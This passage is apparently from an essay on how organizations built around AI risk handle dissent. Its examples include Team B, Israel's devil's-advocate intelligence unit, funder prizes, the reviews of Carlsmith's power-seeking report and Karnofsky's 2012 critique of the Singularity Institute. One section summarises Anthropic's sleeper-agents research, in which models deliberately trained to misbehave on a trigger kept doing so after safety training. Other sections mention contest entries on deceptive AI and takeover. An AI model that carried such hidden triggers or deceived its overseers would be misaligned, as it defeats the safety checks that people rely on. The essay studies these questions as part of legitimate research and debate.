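These were short laboratory tasks that measured the number of thoughts and solutions, not whether a group would give up a cherished belief. Assigned dissent may also be better than none. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a messy planning problem. Some groups used a devil's advocate and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people argue for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer. Both methods assign the disagreement, so the study doesn't show how either compares with genuine dissent.

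If Nemeth is right, MIRI would learn more from employing someone like Matthew Barnett for a year than from asking a loyal researcher to argue his position. The same would be true of Mechanize employing someone from MIRI. Few people would want either job, which is a practical reason to make them temporary and well paid.

### Team B

Even sincere critics can be a poor choice if the people who pick them want a particular answer. In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought that American intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces and asked for a rival analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put off the request, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Three outside groups, together known as Team B, examined the same data as the agencies' own analysts. Two studied Soviet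 air defences and missile accuracy, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978), in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, found that the two technical groups had been useful because both sides made concessions. The group on Soviet objectives represented one segment of opinion, and the committee thought its membership had "predetermined" the result. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents, and someone then leaked the findings to the press.

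In a separate statement, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members. He argued that the exercise was meant to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong, so it made sense to recruit people who had disagreed with them. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had judged the procedure but declined to say who was right about the Soviet Union, even though the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy.

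Team B got at least one forecast badly wrong. According to *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a critical opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, Team B said the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers able to reach the United States by 1984, when they had deployed only 235. The same piece cites a 1989 review which found that the CIA's own annual estimates had substantially exaggerated the Soviet threat. If so, Team B was pushing for an increase in an estimate that was already too high. It is less clear that Team B changed the official estimate. The Senate committee said that a press report of the estimate turning "around 180 degrees" was incorrect. Team B still has defenders. *From the Archives* (2025), from the National Institute for Public Policy, reprints parts of Team B's report with an introduction arguing that some of the analytical faults the report described persist.

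Organizations built on a level of AI risk could easily repeat the mistake of appointing critics from only one side. MIRI could appoint critics who think it is too hopeful about governments, and an AI company could appoint critics who think its safety rules are too strict. Each could truthfully say it had faced hard criticism, though no critic had argued from the side that threatens its thesis. The Senate committee recommended panels that represent a broad range of expert opinion. Moynihan's objection has some force, because a balanced panel can become one more committee looking for consensus. Appointing sincere critics from both directions, and having them write separately, would meet both concerns.

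### The devil's advocate in military intelligence

Egypt and Syria's attack in October 1973 surprised Israel. The day before, five of the six senior analysts of Egyptian and Syrian affairs in Israeli military intelligence thought war was certain or highly likely, but the agency failed to pass on their dissent, and none of the people who relied on its reports knew of it.

In 1974, on the advice of a commission of inquiry, Israeli military intelligence created a department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches, according to Al Majalla. The department is nicknamed *Ifcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". A 2023 book by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza follows the department over five decades. In *Intelligence Supervision*, a review for the Israeli research institute INSS, Kobi Michael reports their finding that the department's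 effectiveness depended on how much the head of military intelligence trusted its chief. The department gets its authority from the organization it is supposed to challenge, and its criticism strains relations with the analysts whose cooperation it needs. Similar efforts at Israel's other intelligence agencies, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, failed.

In 2017 the department wrote a scenario in which Hamas broke through the Gaza border fence and captured five Israeli communities as well as military posts. Military intelligence replied that Hamas neither intended nor was prepared to carry out such a plan, according to ICGS. In September 2023 the department's head argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He made the case in two notes to senior military and political decision makers and in two meetings, one of them before the head of military intelligence, The Times of Israel reported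 in *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Hamas attacked on 7 October. The article relies on a letter the officer wrote two months later, when he had a motive to remember his warnings as clear, but he gave the dates and named the occasions. A 2024 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses found that many junior analysts and border sentries had also raised the alarm, and that their superiors ignored them.

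The department had a mandate, access and nearly fifty years of history, but its superiors apparently had no duty to answer it and may have had an understandable reason to discount it. A department whose job is to contradict the prevailing view will object whether or not that view is wrong, so the fact that it objects is almost no evidence of an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessment has a 5% chance of being wrong. An objection from an analyst who objects to half of wrong assessments and a tenth of right ones raises that chance to 21%, while an objection from a devil's advocate who objects to everything leaves it at 5%. Only the content of the devil's advocate's objection can then change anyone's mind, and a busy general may not read it. A red team would therefore do well to say how strongly it believes each of its arguments, and to report when it finds nothing wrong.

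American intelligence had also failed to foresee the 1973 war, and its own attempt to set up a devil's advocate came to nothing. Colby wanted the intelligence agencies to challenge their consensus automatically as part of their work. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) traces the proposal through the archives. Colby's staff spent most of 1974 on it, largely interviewing the managers it would have affected. They reported that the managers generally found the options least likely to have a real effect the most acceptable. One senior official objected that playing a role drives people to ever more extreme positions, which fits Nemeth's results fairly well.

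In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal. A senior official would appoint a devil's advocate for particular papers, such as those where a mistake would seriously harm American interests, and a written report on the dissent would be required. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it. The CIA did not set up a standing "red cell" for unconventional analysis until days after the attacks of September 2001. Organizations seem most willing to create such teams just after a disaster, which would be too late if the disaster killed everyone.

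### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Evan Hubinger announced Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024 to red-team the company's alignment techniques and evaluations and show how they could fail. Its first large result was a paper on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when given a trigger, and which kept doing so after standard safety training. The finding exposed a weakness in a method Anthropic itself used, and the company published it. So the team does test Anthropic's safety claims. But Anthropic's thesis is that AI may be very dangerous, and evidence that safety training fails supports that thesis. Such a result instead threatens Anthropic's plan to build frontier models anyway, on the grounds that a careful developer at the front is better than a careless one. A team could challenge that plan by asking whether Anthropic's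 presence has sped up the race, or whether its results already point to the pessimistic scenario in *Core Views on AI Safety*. Neither question falls within the mandate Hubinger announced, though the second is close enough that the team could reasonably claim it.

### A dissent in a footnote

Recorded dissent takes less effort than an internal red team. The organization publishes the disagreement alongside the decision, preferably with a name and reasons, so that nobody can later claim everyone agreed. Readers can also check later who was right.

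The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* includes a footnote in which Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired in 2023 to manage its research, disagreed with the decision to put policy and communications first. She accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term was in research. She wanted more empirical researchers and more technical work that regulators could use, such as ways to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. She thought technical arguments aimed at government scientists and AI companies were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected more from influencing the companies' decisions than from regulation over the next one to three years.

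MIRI followed part of this view for a while. In February 2024 Thiergart founded its technical governance team, which works on AI regulation, security and ways to verify international agreements, according to MIRI's profile, *Lisa Thiergart*. The team later sent comments to NIST, the American standards agency. But she lost the broader argument, and MIRI kept communications and policy ahead of research. During 2024 it also parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, whose experience she had wanted to use. MIRI now lists her as a former research lead. She has since become senior director of an Institute for Security and Technology task force on protecting AI companies' systems from the most capable attackers.

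The footnote came before the new team, but that is weak evidence that it led to the team. Thiergart already ran MIRI's research staff and research strategy, so she could probably have started the team without publishing the footnote. Nobody at MIRI seems to have credited the footnote. Thiergart's dissent was also about the plan, since she agreed that AI is dangerous but disagreed about whom to tell and how.

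A dissent about how hard alignment is would be closer to the thesis. In the comments under the update, one MIRI employee said that some of his colleagues were much more optimistic than Nate Soares. He also wrote that he relies on the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, and that without it he would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". The optimists' reasons would therefore have been more useful to print than a disagreement about communications. Wallop made a similar complaint in 1978. He said that the American estimates had for years confined dissent on Soviet intentions to "little footnotes", and that dissenters had only recently won the right to set out their case in parallel text.

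### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy had plenty of internal disagreement about AI, and in December 2025 Yudkowsky asked whether any of it had mattered. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* describes what he took to be the funder's official view before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In that view, powerful AI was about thirty or more years away, as in the biological anchors forecast, and the chance that it would ruin humanity was below 10%, as in a report by Joe Carlsmith. He says Open Philanthropy staff told him that these reports represented the outlook that would govern MIRI's chances of a grant. He asked whether anyone who argued for earlier dates or higher risk had been allowed to direct substantial money, or whether the funder had ever put its reputation behind those views. He was not interested in hearing that people had argued for them internally or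 that dissenters had been free to give talks.

Most of the early replies addressed what people believed. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, pointed to Toby Ord as a typical Oxford member of the movement. In 2017, Ord's median date for AGI was about fifteen years away, and he later put the existential risk from AI at 10%. Ord then reported a poll he had run in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. Eight staff members drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

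The poll is good evidence against one of Yudkowsky's claims, that Oxford's effective altruists believed in long timelines. Six of the eight respondents expected AGI within eighteen years, and they answered privately, years before anyone argued about who had been right. But the poll covered only eight people at one institute, none of whom controlled Open Philanthropy's grants, and it didn't measure how dangerous they thought AI would be. MacAskill's evidence concerns people somewhat closer to the grants. He recalled that people around the funder, including close advisers, generally expected AI sooner than the biological anchors report forecast, though he called this a subjective impression.

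Others disputed that the official view was bad. Barnett noted that the biological anchors report had forecast something extreme, software that could speed up world economic growth to 20–30% a year, and that his own median for that is still around 2045. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, had seen the reports as sincere attempts to open the funder's reasoning to criticism. Yudkowsky accepted that they were sincere, but accused Open Philanthropy of not knowing that it is very hard to keep one's beliefs independent of what pleases funders and friends.

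If a funder's dissenters can't affect its grants, that is a defect even when its official view of AI risk is correct, because the funder would make the same grants if that view were wrong.

The reply that best fits Yudkowsky's question came from people who knew the funder's staff. They said that most of its spending on AI safety went to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risk than his two figures, because staff thought money could do more in those cases. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that dissenters were in charge. Suppose a funder gives a 15% chance to powerful AI arriving within sixteen years, as the biological anchors report did in 2020, and a dollar spent preparing for that case does eight times as much good (an invented figure) as a dollar spent on the later one. The early case then scores 1.2 (0.15 × 8) and the later one 0.85, so the funder should put more weight on the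 early case while still believing it is unlikely. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI is ambiguous for the same reason. It could reflect an ally inside the funder, or a hedge by people who thought MIRI was probably wrong.

The funder's internal grant files could settle much of this. For each large AI grant before November 2022, they should show what dates and risk the investigator assumed, who approved the grant, and whether it would have passed on the official numbers. Records of rejected proposals matter as much. Yudkowsky is largely right if superiors rejected grants because the staff proposing them had shorter timelines, and largely wrong if such grants regularly went through on the proposers' own estimates. The funder could publish a sample of these files with the grantees' names removed.

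## Commissioned critiques and prizes

Unlike members of an internal red team, outside critics don't draw a salary from the organization they criticize, but it can still pay them. It can commission reviews of a particular document or offer a prize to anyone who makes a good enough case against its position. A prize may reach people whom nobody inside would have thought to ask.

### The Future Fund's prize

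The Future Fund was the philanthropic fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and AI was one of its main concerns. In September 2022, Beckstead and colleagues offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that informed the Fund's basic assumptions about AI (*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, 2022). They thought it possible that their interest in AI was "a misguided sideshow", that AI deserved even more of their attention, or that they were working on the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and finding out would change how they gave away hundreds of millions of dollars.

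Nick Beckstead, once Karnofsky's housemate and by then the head of the Fund, supplied the probabilities. He would have been roughly indifferent between betting for and against at those odds. He defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any person's job for $25 an hour or less. He thought it was 20% likely by 2043 and 60% likely by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, he thought there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or lose much of its own potential.

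An entrant would win $500,000 for moving one of these figures to a first threshold and $1.5 million for moving it past a second. The last column gives the likelihood ratio needed and whether the evidence must count for or against the claim.

| Claim | Beckstead's figure | Threshold | Prize | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | $500,000 | 2.3 against |
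| | | 35% | $500,000 | 3.1 for |
| | | 3% | $1.5 million | 5.7 against |
| | | 75% | $1.5 million | 17 for |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | $500,000 | 2.3 against |
| | | 45% | $500,000 | 3.3 for |
| | | 3% | $1.5 million | 8.1 against |
| | | 75% | $1.5 million | 12 for |

In the first row, the odds have to fall from 0.176 (15 to 85) to 0.075 (7 to 93), a factor of 2.3, so the evidence would have to be 2.3 times as probable if the claim is false as it would be if the claim is true.

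On the question of catastrophe, a sceptic could therefore win the same money with weaker evidence than someone who thought Beckstead too optimistic. The difference was largest for the $1.5 million prizes, where reaching 3% took a likelihood ratio of 5.7 and reaching 75% took 17. This apparent bias towards reassurance came from spacing the probabilities evenly by proportion, since 3% is a fifth of 15% and 75% is five times 15%. If the good done by a grant against AI risk is proportional to the size of the risk, the two changes matter about equally to a grantmaker. Beckstead should also have expected reassuring evidence more often than alarming evidence. If an investigation was certain to leave him at either 7% or 35%, he would have to end at 7% five times in seven for the average to stay at 15%. At an organization that began at 90%, critics who thought the danger small would have the harder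 task.

A ratio of 2.3 is harder to reach than it sounds, because Beckstead already knew the standard arguments on both sides and a new essay counts only for what it adds. With $1.5 million on offer, able writers would probably produce persuasive essays whichever side was right, so persuasiveness alone would be weak evidence. A winner would probably have needed to present a new fact or find an error in the reasoning behind Beckstead's figure.

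The payments also came in steps. Someone who moved Beckstead from 15% to 8% would have missed the $500,000 prize and could have hoped only for a smaller award. In the comments, the forecaster Nuño Sempere proposed paying a fixed sum for each "bit" of change, meaning each doubling or halving of the odds. The four prizes for catastrophe worked out at about $310,000 to $600,000 a bit. Sempere pointed out that stepped payments encourage entrants to leave out evidence for the other side, and that if two entries together crossed a threshold, the first might earn nothing. Owen Cotton-Barratt answered that an update a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to the funder as one that reaches it, because it changes about a tenth as much spending and improves that spending by about a tenth as much. Both points hold, since Sempere was concerned with entrants' honesty and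 Cotton-Barratt with the benefit to the Fund.

Some strong criticisms could not win a main prize. Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought it would be very hard to persuade anyone to lower the 15% estimate to 1.5%, but much easier to show that solving alignment would cost ten times as much as the Fund supposed. Either would reduce the value of AI grants by the same factor, but the main prizes covered only the first. Beckstead replied that the Fund had started with something it could communicate and judge fairly cleanly.

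The prize specified thresholds and a date, 23 December 2022, but no observable event that would change the Fund's mind. The thresholds were levels of Beckstead's own belief, so in effect the Fund's position would change when his did. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they didn't know what could move them, though they might be persuaded if technical experts who were comfortable with probabilities reached quite different conclusions and explained the errors in the best existing arguments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had started writing a case that the risk was higher, but couldn't tell whether it addressed Beckstead's main uncertainties.

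The commenter nostalgebraist asked why sceptical experts would bother. Open Philanthropy had already paid academics to review reports by Tom Davidson, on which Beckstead relied, and several had disagreed strongly without any visible effect. The economist Dietrich Vollrath had called the probability of explosive economic growth "Like 0% low." Davidson replied that he had answered each review and that the reviewers had also praised the work. He thought the exercise was useful because he no longer had to worry that he had completely missed a big consideration, and he knew which points the experts disputed. This is a fair defence of commissioning reviews, but a review can succeed by his standard without changing the conclusion.

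Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. They arranged for Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought an entry had earned one of the largest prizes and the Fund disagreed, the Fund would pay at least $200,000, to at most one entrant per question.

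The panel protected entrants better than it protected the Fund from error, because it could not change Beckstead's probabilities or redirect a grant. It would also see only entries that had attracted votes or nominations, and most entrants would post on forums whose readers already took AI risk seriously. One commenter noted that half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy contest had drawn almost no votes, and that the judges might easily have missed those entries if the judges had not promised to read everything.

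Nobody found out how well the design worked, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, seven weeks after the announcement and six weeks before the deadline. The Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying that entrants would probably never receive the money and should save their work for a contest Open Philanthropy was planning. A funder that wants critics to spend months on an entry could reduce the risk of leaving them unpaid by first placing the prize money with a third party.

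### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest offered much less. Its judges chose six of the 135 entries to share $225,000, according to the announcement by its employee Jason Schukraft:

- The first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within thirty years, and to Quintin Pope, who denied that human evolution gives any reason to expect an AI's abilities to outrun its alignment suddenly.
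- The second prizes, of $37,500, went to David Wheaton, who put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default below 1%, and to Zach Freitas-Groff, who estimated the chance of an AI takeover from comparable cases.
- The third prizes, of $25,000, went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and to Alex Bates, who argued that the usual averages overstate the risk.

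Schukraft said that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder. Open Philanthropy thus avoided the mistake of Team B's sponsors, who chose critics who shared their suspicion. But its expected dates could also be criticised as too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who did not win, argued that anyone who relied on the biological anchors forecast should expect transformative AI sooner, and later data on algorithmic progress also moved that forecast earlier.

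*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which Bates wrote for the Future Fund, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. If Beckstead had adopted that figure as the answer to his own question, Bates would have won $1.5 million instead of $25,000. But the figure depends on how one averages other people's estimates. Bates took the geometric mean of their odds, which means multiplying n odds together and taking the nth root. A commenter reported that the ordinary average of the probabilities was 9.7%, which would have been too high to meet even the Fund's 7% threshold. A few high answers dominate an ordinary average. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the ordinary average is 9.9%, while the geometric method gives about 2%. Jaime Sevilla, who studies forecasting, defended the geometric method on its record but objected that Bates had treated the stages of the argument as independent.

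When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's mind, Schukraft answered that the funder had no single view on such questions. He wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the staff who had judged them. He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, since the contest sought the best challenges.

Judges who already know most of the arguments should not move far, so a small change is not in itself a failure. But "not a ton" is too vague. A judge who went from 10% to 8% might describe the change that way, and it would still reduce the value of the funder's AI grants by about a fifth. Schukraft's announcement gives no probabilities from before or after the contest. It also says that the judges did not endorse every argument and that they liked some entries for clearly stating a conclusion they rejected. The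 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had published a rebuttal of the essay on financial markets, complained that readers could not tell which points had persuaded the judges. He expected the effort on both sides to go to waste.

Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it considered the best recent challenge to its view of AI. It had not funded the tournament itself, but in December 2022 it had recommended grants to the institute worth $6.3 million over three years. Those grants were 28 times the contest's prize money and were for a group whose results had gone against Open Philanthropy's view, so they are probably a better sign than the prizes that it wanted contrary evidence.

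### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had commissioned reviews of one of its own reports on AI risk, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith divided the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying them gave about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. When he posted the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* for comment, he said it reflected his personal views, not the funder's.

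The funder sought outside opinions, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects them with Carlsmith's replies. Ten reviews appeared in December 2021 and two more later. The reviewers' overall estimates of the risk ranged from about one in five million (the philosopher David Thorstad) to over 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). Seven of the first ten reviewers gave lower estimates than Carlsmith.

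One of the seven came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was working at the Future Fund when it launched its prize. He gave a 25% chance that the relevant AI systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe overall, which implies about a 2% chance of catastrophe if the systems arrive. The prize used a slightly different question, and he may have changed his mind by 2022. But if he still held that view and had persuaded Beckstead of it, Beckstead's estimate would have fallen below the 3% threshold, though the rules barred staff from winning. An organization can sometimes find a substantial critic of its figures among its own employees, but the Future Fund published only its head's figures.

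Good Judgment later repeated the exercise with 21 superforecasters. The Future Fund had started this project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX failed. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build and afford highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
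| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The 1% is the superforecasters' own overall estimate. Multiplying their answers to the six premises gives only 0.2%, because people often give a different answer when they estimate a chain of events step by step than when asked directly.

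Estimating each premise separately showed where the two sides disagreed, which a prize for the best essay need not do. The superforecasters' figures for the first three premises multiply to a 42% chance that people can build such AI, want to, and find alignment much harder than misalignment, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. The last three premises multiply to 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. So the two sides disagreed mainly about whether people would catch and correct dangerous systems in time, which is also what divides MIRI from Mechanize. Knowing this is more useful to a funder deciding what research might settle the question than an overall estimate from either side.

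The superforecasters also put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. The question is close to Beckstead's, and their estimate is below his 7% threshold. A similar panel would have been hard to use as a check on his prize, because a sceptical essay could not move its members down to a level they were already below.

Carlsmith had by then moved in the other direction. In a May 2022 note he raised his estimate to over 10%, which requires a likelihood ratio of at least 2.1. His *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains why. His original figures implied that if the dangerous kind of AI became feasible, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would survive it with its prospects intact. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he didn't expect to feel that confident. He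 was unsure whether the evidence since 2021 justified the increase, and thought he might have been wrong before.

The reviews may have contributed, but an unpaid reader had raised a similar objection in a comment under the *Draft report*. The reader restated the 5% as 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, and added, "This seems like an awful lot of confidence to me!"

Carlsmith moved somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates, since higher numbers from them would have made him more worried. He did not move heavily, because their written arguments had not persuaded him, he didn't know how far to trust their record on such distant questions, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He was writing for himself, so neither his increase nor this smaller decrease changed Open Philanthropy's position.

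### GiveWell's contest

In autumn 2022 GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, asked the public to criticize its cost-effectiveness analyses, which estimate how much good a charity does for each dollar. In *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses*, it said excellent entries might change how it allocated millions of dollars.

GiveWell received 49 entries. One of its researchers read them all, sorted them into 100 separate suggestions, and began tracking how urgent each was and whether GiveWell would work on it. Two entries won $20,000 each and eight won $5,000. The other 39 earned $500 each for proposing a change that could make a material difference. When GiveWell announced the winners in December 2022, it also said what it expected to change:

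- Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present proposed corrections to its analysis of water chlorination. GiveWell planned to adopt some of them, which it thought would change its estimate for one programme by very roughly 5 to 10%. It refused to add a study they wanted included, because it found the size of the effect implausible.
- Noah Haber argued that GiveWell did not allow properly for uncertainty. GiveWell said it had never fully dealt with this problem and might change its approach across all its programmes.
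- Akash Kulgod argued that adding iron to food in India does less good per dollar than GiveWell thought. His entry prompted new research into anaemia there, though GiveWell expected its view to change little.

Work continued after GiveWell announced the winners of its Change Our Mind Contest. The EA Forum's page on the contest lists later posts that reply to the entry on iron and set out a plan for handling uncertainty.

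The largest quantified change came from a critique GiveWell had not solicited. In July 2022, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that the long-term benefits of treating children for worms fade over time, whereas GiveWell's model held them constant. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate of the treatment's cost-effectiveness by 10 to 30%, and thought this change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. It paid the institute $20,000 and credited the critique with inspiring the contest.

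Haber's criticism also applies to organizations built on a level of AI risk. If ten programmes are equally good and the estimates contain random errors, the programme that ranks first is the one whose error raised its estimate the most. For the same reason, a founder who compares many causes and picks the one that looks most important, or an investor who picks the technology that looks most promising, will tend to have overestimated their choice.

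Criticism of a cost model is easier to act on than criticism of a thesis, because a critic can dispute one cell of a spreadsheet and both sides can see how the total changes. Carlsmith's six premises offer some of the same advantage, but nobody can look up the right probability for any of them.

Small corrections also matter more to GiveWell. It divides money among several programmes that it considers similarly good, so a fall of 10% in one estimate can send the next grant elsewhere. An AI funder may be choosing between causes that it thinks differ by much larger factors. If its AI grants look three times as valuable as its next best option when the risk is 15%, they still look 1.4 times as valuable at 7%, and no money moves until the estimate falls below 5%. (The factor of three is invented.)

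GiveWell's staff also have less to lose from changing their minds. A researcher who lowers the estimate for deworming has other programmes to study, while a team hired to reduce AI risk would have to explain why it should still exist if it lowered its estimate of that risk. Entries to GiveWell's contest had to address its cost-effectiveness analyses, so the contest did not invite a comparable challenge, such as an argument that donors should stop comparing charities this way. Even on this narrower question, GiveWell thought the entries were unlikely to change which charities it recommended.

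An AI organization could run the same kind of contest for its plan. MIRI could publish its estimates of how much a dollar spent on advocacy changes the chances of an international agreement, and a company could do the same for its spending on safety research. Critics could then correct specific figures in the model, though the organization's thesis about the level of AI risk would be an assumption of the model rather than an output.

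### Judges with a stake in the answer

In each of these cases, the people whose beliefs were in question judged the criticism. The Future Fund kept every final decision for itself, allowed no appeal and did not plan to explain individual results. Beckstead defended this by saying that the Fund was trying to improve its own beliefs, not to issue verdicts for anyone else. That is reasonable, since only Beckstead could say whether he was persuaded, but outsiders can still judge whether an argument is good. Thorstad suggested adding judges who worried less about AI than the typical effective altruist, because people find it hard to evaluate views very different from their own.

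A funder could also give outsiders some control over how it responds to critiques. If it spends $100 million a year on AI risk, it could let an independent panel's median estimate of the risk determine where $10 million of that goes. The money would go to AI work when the estimate was above a published threshold and to the funder's next cause when it was below. Staff would control the other $90 million. A critic who convinced the panel could redirect grants even if the staff remained unconvinced. The funder would have to choose the panel carefully, as the Team B episode showed, and accept that the panel might be wrong.

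An organization that runs a contest also gets credit for openness before anyone can see whether it has changed anything. Open Philanthropy's prizes cost $225,000, while the Future Fund said in its announcement that better answers might redirect hundreds of millions in grants. An organization that wanted only the credit could afford a contest as easily as one ready to change, so a contest alone is weak evidence of readiness. Outsiders would learn more if each judge recorded a probability before and after reading the entries, and if the organization listed the grants it had altered. GiveWell came closest to this when it put a dollar figure on the deworming critique.

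Organizations that think the risk is low could run the same kind of contest. AI companies already pay outsiders to find flaws in their products, but not in their view of the risk. If a company's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, they could offer a prize for moving them to 5%. The winner would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.2, slightly less than the Future Fund required of a sceptic aiming for 3%. Unlike the charities, the company would risk having plaintiffs or regulators cite an essay that it had publicly called convincing. Its lawyers would probably advise it to commission the critique privately, and then nobody outside could check whether it had answered the critic.

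## Criticism that nobody commissioned

Unlike a contest entrant, a critic who writes unprompted chooses the question, and may pick one that nobody inside the organization would have offered money for, such as whether its accounts are in order. But nobody has promised to read the result. Three long published attacks on organizations worried about AI, or on their forecasts, are documented well enough to see what changed afterwards.

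### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

On GiveWell's blog (2010), Holden Karnofsky agreed that AI carried enormous risks but did not think the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, was a good place to give money. He said he was open to changing his mind in either direction. In May 2012, he set out the reasons for his doubts in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

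The institute wanted to design a Friendly AI, an extremely capable agent. Even if 100 brilliant people checked the design and found no flaw, Karnofsky put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, the tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. A tool AI would likewise calculate the best action and show it to someone, whereas an agent would carry it out. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant, partly because specialized AIs might transform the world first. He concluded that if the institute's work had any effect, it would increase the risk of extinction.

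He was just as hard on the organization, which he said had few impressive endorsements and no clear goals to measure it by. Its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational without much to show for it, and he suspected them of hiring and listening to people who shared their preconceptions. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, 22% of that year's budget.

Karnofsky was more specific than most critics about what would change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies authorized by the institute, and said that on-record support for its specific arguments from two of its best-known backers, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, would shift his view somewhat. He also showed a draft to the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, who agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. The post was hard for the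 institute to ignore because it became the most-upvoted article on the forum Less Wrong, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*.

Muehlhauser authorized three texts as the official reply, totaling 13,940 words, a little over a quarter of what Karnofsky had offered to read. In the longest, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser conceded most of the complaints about management. Another listed what the institute had already fixed. It now had a donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, and three or four people regularly checking the bank accounts. Muehlhauser remarked that much of this came straight from a beginner's manual for nonprofits. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

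But he dated all these changes from September 2011, eight months before the critique. The exchange seems to have produced only one new commitment, a plan for an outside audit, which a reader had asked about and which Muehlhauser said would have to wait for donations. Karnofsky may have had some influence earlier, because his doubts had been public since 2010 and he had raised several of the same complaints with the institute's representatives in a 2011 interview. New management is the simpler explanation, as Muehlhauser arrived in September 2011 and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits his tenure with making the institute more professional.

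The institute kept its argument about AI. Yudkowsky replied that a planning tool would need the same specialists as an agent, because it has hidden dangers of its own. For example, a patient might ask such a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, be told that he will certainly die soon, and kill himself, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice, since a car applies stability control without the driver's approval. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent. After these replies, Karnofsky still thought the institute was promoting a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development.

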